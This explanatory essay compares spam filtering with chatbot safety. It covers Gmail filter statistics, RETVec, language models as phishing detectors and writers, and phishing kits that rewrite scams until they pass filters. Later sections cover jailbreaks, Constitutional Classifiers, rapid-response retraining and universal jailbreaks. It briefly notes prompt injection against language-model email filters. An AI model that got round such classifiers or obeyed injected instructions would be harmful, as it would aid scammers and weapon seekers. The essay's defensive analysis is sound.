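| 2019 | Over 99.9% | Spam, phishing and malware kept out of inboxes |
| 2019 | About 100 million a day | Extra spam blocked by new models |
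| 2023 | Nearly 15 billion a day | Unwanted messages blocked |
| 2023 | 38% better | Spam detection after a new text encoding |
| 2024 | 20% more | Spam blocked after adding a language model |
| 2026 | Over 100 million a day | Phishing attempts blocked |

The 2015 figure measures the share of inbox messages that were spam, not the share of spam that the filter caught. At that level, an inbox with 1,000 legitimate messages could hold about one spam message. The filter would have caught 99.9% of the spam if spammers had sent that person 1,000 messages, and 99.99% if they had sent 10,000.

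Several of the other figures are only lower limits. Google could describe a filter as blocking "more than 99.9%" of spam both before and after it improved from 99.9% to 99.99%. With 15 billion unwanted messages a day, that improvement would cut the number reaching inboxes from about 15 million to about 1.5 million. The phishing figure is also a lower limit. Google had already reported blocking more than 100 million phishing messages a day in April 2020, so the 2026 figure is weak evidence of what happened in between. A count of blocked messages also rises when criminals send more.

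The two figures from 2019 are hard to reconcile. If the filter was already catching 99.9% of spam and still missing 100 million messages a day, spammers would have had to send Gmail users 100 billion a day. Perhaps the 99.9% already included the improvement. If so, at 15 billion spam messages a day, the earlier catch rate would have been closer to 99.2%.

The series therefore suggests that Gmail's filter has stayed very good, but it cannot show whether the filter improved after 2015. The later figures do not include an updated false positive rate, and Google has not explained how it estimates unreported spam.

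Outside evidence does not establish Gmail's false positive rate. Gmail is not among the eleven products named in the September 2026 test by Răileanu and Luca, and half the companies in that test kept their results private. Alaa reports in *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says* that the share of senders' mail reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 90.97% to 81.57% between the first and third quarters of 2026. The data come from Validity, a company that advises senders. The fall does not measure false positives, because some of the mail that missed the inbox may have been marketing that recipients did not want.

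### An encoding that tolerates misspelling

The 38% in the table comes from RETVec, which Google added to Gmail's filter to deal with disguised words. A neural network works on numbers, so a program called a vectorizer first converts the text. Most vectorizers split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and a misspelled word breaks into unfamiliar pieces. Look-alike letters cause the same problem because a computer treats them as unrelated characters. The Latin "a" has the code number 97, while an identical-looking Cyrillic letter has 1072.

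Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, describe a vectorizer with no vocabulary:

1. It takes up to 16 characters of each word and writes each character's code number as 24 binary digits, which gives 384 numbers per word. This works for any script.
2. A small neural network with about 230,000 weights compresses these into 256 numbers.
3. The researchers trained that network on words from 157 languages, mostly in versions with letters deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped. It learned to give a damaged word nearly the same numbers as the original.

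To test the method, they trained models to sort news stories by topic, then ran three programs that change characters in the text until a model makes a mistake.

| Vectorizer | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece, a common vocabulary method | 89.8% | 25.8% | 71.3% |
| fastText, the best of the older methods | 92.6% | 40.5% | 56.3% |
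| RETVec | 93.7% | 51.7% | 44.8% |

RETVec was clearly harder to fool, yet nearly half the attacks still worked. Deleted letters gave it the most trouble.

Google (2023) reported that RETVec had improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the filter's use of Google's specialized chips by 83%. The 38% is probably the reduction in missed spam, because the detection rate itself could have risen by 38% only if the old filter caught less than 73% of spam. In the RETVec paper's test of one Gmail model, with the false positive rate held at 0.80%, RETVec raised the catch rate by about 0.51 percentage points. This reduced the share of spam missed by 38%, from about 1.3% to 0.8%.

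That is a large gain from changing one component. The false positive rate in this test was 16 times the 0.05% Google had reported for Gmail as a whole, perhaps because the test mail was unusually difficult or because other parts of the filter correct many of the model's mistakes.

Spammers still disguise words. The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) describes a campaign that sent up to 2.37 million emails each weekday and used invisible characters to split words about money. Spammers did the same with HTML comments in 2003. The figure counts messages sent, so it doesn't show how many filters the trick beat. RETVec doesn't protect against a spammer who spells every word correctly and changes the wording instead.

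### Language models as filters

Google said in a December 2024 post that the language model it added to Gmail was trained on spam, phishing and malware, and reviewed 1,000 times as much user-reported spam each day as before. This matters for retraining because checking users' reports had been slow work for people. Google has since extended similar methods to phones. *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages* (Moon, 2026) covers one such feature, which uses Google's own language model. *Google Says Chrome Cut 7 Billion Unwanted Android Notifications Per Day* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a large reduction from machine learning on the phone, limits on sending and stricter permissions combined, so nobody can tell how much machine learning contributed.

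General-purpose language models can also recognize phishing without special training. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of phishing emails with no false positives. Models did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was. But the test contained 363 phishing emails and only 18 legitimate ones, so even a filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in ten would have had a 15% chance of producing no false positives.

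A test with more legitimate mail produced worse results. The percentages in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) are consistent with a set of 9 phishing and 170 legitimate emails, which the researchers also tested in other languages.

| Model | Phishing caught, English | Legitimate mail flagged, English | Legitimate mail flagged, Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 9 | 2.4% | 30.6% |
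| GPT-4o | 8 of 9 | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Grok-3 | 9 of 9 | 24.1% | 44.1% |

Even the best of these false positive rates is nearly 50 times the limit Google gave for Gmail in 2015. Newer models may do better, but a mail provider would still want to set a model's threshold using a lot of legitimate mail in every language its customers use. Language models also have a new weakness, because an email may contain instructions addressed to the model. Inserting such instructions, rewording the email or changing its language defeated the tested models in 10% to 40% of attempts.

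A filter that reads only the message misses some evidence. In the fake German payment reminder of August 2026, for example, the danger appeared only after the recipient followed a link.

### How much spam do language models write?

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that language models had written at least 51% of the spam in their sample by April 2025. For business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier, the share was about 14%. The sample contained hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught.

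Nobody can be certain who wrote a given email. The researchers got round this by using mail from before November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, as a sample of human writing. Any old email that a detector labels as AI-written is almost certainly an error, which reveals the detector's false positive rate. The true share of AI-written mail is then

(share flagged − false positive rate) / (catch rate − false positive rate).

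Estimates of the share of emails written by AI will tend to be too low if they ignore the ones a detector misses. Suppose a detector flags 51% of all emails, catches 90% of AI-written ones and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. With these hypothetical rates, the true AI-written share would be (51 − 1)/(90 − 1), or about 56%.

Other errors could push the estimate up. The calculation assumes that people wrote in 2025 as they had in 2022, but some may have picked up a chatbot's style or run their own text through a grammar tool. The sample also leaves out emails that Barracuda missed, and most of the recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken.

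The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mostly using AI to correct typos and grammar "rather than altering attack strategies". Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) also describes signs that attackers were testing different wordings to see which got past filters and drew more clicks. Asaf Cidon of Columbia was more worried about cheap voice cloning, according to TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*.

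By 2026, phishing messages routinely differed from one another. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress examined hundreds of phishing incidents and found no two identical messages. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared emails that five language models wrote to the same person and found that two emails typically shared only 20% to 23% of their combined vocabulary. Matching against known spam is of little use for catching such messages. Spammers had caused a milder form of this problem since the early 2000s by padding their messages with random text.

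The security company Proofpoint described a more elaborate case in The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026). One attacker wrote to more than 30 estate agents at the same company, each time from a different account and about a different property. Every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting. Proofpoint argues that filters should look at what the sender wants the recipient to do. It sells such a filter, but Graham made a similar argument in 2002, that spammers can disguise almost everything except the sales pitch.

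### Does AI-written phishing work better?

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of personalized phishing so far, which involved about 7,700 people at a university and was part of its security training. A program searched the web for each person's email address, and language models summarized the results and wrote a tailored message.

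| Kind of email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic | 3.9% |
| Personalized by language models | 10.0% |
| Personalized by people | 24.2% |

Generic emails did about equally well whether people or language models wrote them, so the gain came from personalization rather than better prose. The models ran on the researchers' own computers and used only the first five search results, so the results probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The study also measured clicks, which don't always lead to stolen passwords.

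*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reported an earlier trial, with 112 participants, in which people also wrote more effective phishing emails than GPT-4 did. Between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked in GPT-4's emails, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using a set of psychological rules.

The advantage of a language model is its low price. Czybik and colleagues estimate about $0.03 per email, so writing to 1,000 people would cost $30 and bring about 61 more clicks than a generic message. Someone trying to empty a bank account can easily afford that. The old kind of spam would lose money at that price, since a million emails would cost $30,000 and the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign earned about $8 per million. Ordinary spammers can save money by having a model write a few versions and sending each to many people.

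Rewording can also defeat older filters. In one trial, SpamAssassin let through up to 73.7% of spam that a language model had rewritten, but no more than 0.4% of spam in which a program had swapped words using a dictionary. At 0.17 cents a message, rewriting a million emails individually would have cost $1,700. In a Teesside University study, *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, researchers sent 63 emails written by GPT-4o to accounts at large providers. Gmail and Outlook let most of them through, while Yahoo blocked most. A real campaign would be easier to detect than these test messages, because a provider would see many recipients, a sender's history and probably a malicious link.

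Defenders can generate reworded spam too. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) used GPT-4 and Llama 3 to rephrase a public collection of phishing emails, then trained three classifiers on the results. An operator who does this before criminals do doesn't have to wait for real examples to arrive and be labeled. But the classifier learns the rewordings that the operator's model produces, and criminals may use a different model.

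### Scams at industrial scale

On 12 June 2026 Google sued a suspected Chinese group that it called the Outsider Enterprise. According to Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026), Google accuses the group of sending 2.5 million text messages to Android users in two weeks of May. The messages warned of compromised accounts or gave news of a parcel, and linked to sites that asked for confidential information. Google linked the group to 9,000 fake websites and over a million web addresses, so many that a list of blocked addresses would quickly go out of date.

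Google alleges that members encouraged one another to use Gemini to write the code for these sites. The complaint gives no figure for the victims' losses. Google also worked with three American phone companies to block the messages. A lawsuit can target parts of the operation that a filter does not affect, but earlier cases involving botnets and payment accounts suggest that its effect will depend on how soon the group can replace those parts.

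Criminals without such an organization can rent or buy the tools. Maundrill (2026), in *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious*, describes a phishing service with a built-in AI writing studio. In November 2026 the security company Varonis reported on TheMailer, a $6,000 kit that can use six chatbots. The kit tests a scam email against spam filters and automatically rewrites it until it gets through (Udinmwen, 2026, *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*). It also removes patterns typical of machine writing, which would make later estimates of AI-written spam less reliable.

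Spammers were already testing and changing messages at Hotmail by 2007. An ordinary criminal can now buy a kit that handles the whole cycle, including fluent rewriting. A message that passes the filters available to the kit may still fail at Gmail, which also considers the sender's record.

### When both halves run without people

Facebook divided its contest with attackers into phases, and such a kit shortens the one in which an attacker looks for a way around the filter. Defenders are shortening their own phases by using models to sort reports and generate training examples. The example below uses invented times to show the result. A scam gets through until the filter learns to block it, and the attacker then starts looking for a new version.

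| | Time to block a version | Time to find the next | Share of the time the scam gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on both sides | 12 hours | 24 hours | 33% |
| Automated attacker | 12 hours | 1 hour | 92% |
| Automation on both sides | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 33% |

If both sides speed up equally, users see as much of the scam as before. But the filter is now updated 16 times a day instead of once every day and a half, and each update could go wrong. If one update in 1,000 blocks a lot of legitimate mail, that would happen about every two months instead of every four years.

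The two sides may not speed up equally. An attacker who sends a message to his own account learns in seconds whether the filter caught it, whereas a provider may not learn of a miss until a victim complains. A provider can reduce the attacker's advantage by hiding its verdict, as Facebook did with suspected phishers, or by limiting how many messages a new account can send.

There is little public evidence on response times, and the figures from Brightmail and Facebook date from 2002 and 2011. Laurie Richardson, Google's head of Trust & Safety, called the contest "a game of volume" in October 2026. Ramírez's article describes AI as speeding up both abuse and Google's corrections but gives no times for Gmail. Outsiders cannot tell which side automation has helped more until a large provider publishes the delay between the first message of a campaign and the first block.

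### Filters around chatbots

The companies that build chatbots now run retraining loops of their own. Training may lead a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people look for "jailbreaks", phrasings that get around the refusal. Companies therefore add classifiers that scan the prompt, the answer or both, and stop the exchange if it seems to give serious help with something like a biological weapon.

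*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, explains how to train such filters without waiting for attacks. The researchers listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then used language models to generate examples of each, along with translations and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers as the chatbot wrote them, so that the second could stop an answer partway through.

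In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. An earlier version was more expensive and refused far too many harmless requests. Wrongful refusals, the filter's false positives, are most likely to affect people with honest questions about biology or chemistry.

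Both the computing required and the rate of refusals soon fell. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a lightweight first check on every exchange, which passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing. The design needed about a fortieth of the computing of a single large classifier that read every exchange. It refused 0.05% of real traffic, a rate that would mean about 50,000 refusals on 100 million harmless requests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025), a safety report, describes a similar arrangement in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model assesses them. Google's advertising filter had already used a coarse model followed by specialized ones in 2011.

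Defenders still have to retrain their filters on new attacks. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues took one example of each of several jailbreak strategies, used a language model to produce many variations, and retrained a classifier on them. This cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and of attacks using modified strategies by a factor of more than 15. Patches to spam filters also work best against the tricks that prompted them. As in Lowd and Meek's experiment, the attackers had no chance to study the retrained filter and try again.

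People have evaded filters of this kind, both in paid tests and on systems open to the public.

### One more spam message, or one dangerous answer

A spam filter that lets through one message in 10,000 is excellent. If spammers send a user 10,000 messages, one arrives and the user deletes it. Now suppose a chatbot's filter lets through one dangerous request in 10,000, and people make 10,000 serious attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

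1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000,

or about 63%. Making the filter ten times better reduces this to about 10%. The calculation treats attempts as independent, but attackers learn from failures and share what works, so the real risk could be higher.

Retraining a chatbot after it has given a prohibited answer achieves less than updating a spam filter. A mail provider that blocks a spam campaign after an hour protects everyone who would have received it later. A chatbot company can stop others from getting the same answer, but it can't take the answer back from the person who has it. The company may never learn about the failure, because a person who wanted the answer will not report it, whereas someone whose card is stolen usually complains.

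One answer is seldom enough to do great harm. Anthropic's researchers focused on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions, because making a weapon would require many correct answers. If someone needed ten answers and each had an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance of getting all ten on the first try would be one in ten billion. A universal jailbreak removes that protection, since a method that works for the first question will probably work for the rest.

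### Does the lesson of spam carry over?

In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a situation low-stakes if no handful of decisions matters much. An operator can then keep retraining a system on recent data and accept some bad decisions while it adapts. Spam filtering fits this description closely. Christiano treated high-stakes situations as a separate problem because the damage may be done before the next round of training.

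Peng and colleagues are more willing to rely on the loop for chatbots. They argue that since nobody has built a model that resists every jailbreak, companies should watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block whole classes of them. A chatbot company has some advantages over a mail provider here, because it sees every prompt, including the failed attempts before a successful one, and can close an account while its owner is still experimenting.

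*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), by Ziegler and colleagues, starts from the concern that a single failure of a powerful system could be catastrophic. They trained a classifier to reject story passages in which someone gets hurt, then retrained it on examples that had fooled it. Contractors using a tool built to help them find failures then needed 26 minutes to find one, up from 13. Doubling an attacker's work might put a spammer with thin profits out of business, but it would hardly stop someone who needs to succeed only once and is willing to spend a month trying.

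Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr doubt that experience with earlier classifiers is reassuring. They argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that researchers made slow progress even on simple problems, such as recognizing slightly altered images, and that attacks on language models are less clearly defined and harder to measure. People can usually agree on whether a message is spam, but they may disagree about whether an explanation of how a virus spreads gives dangerous help. A classifier trained on their labels will reflect that disagreement.
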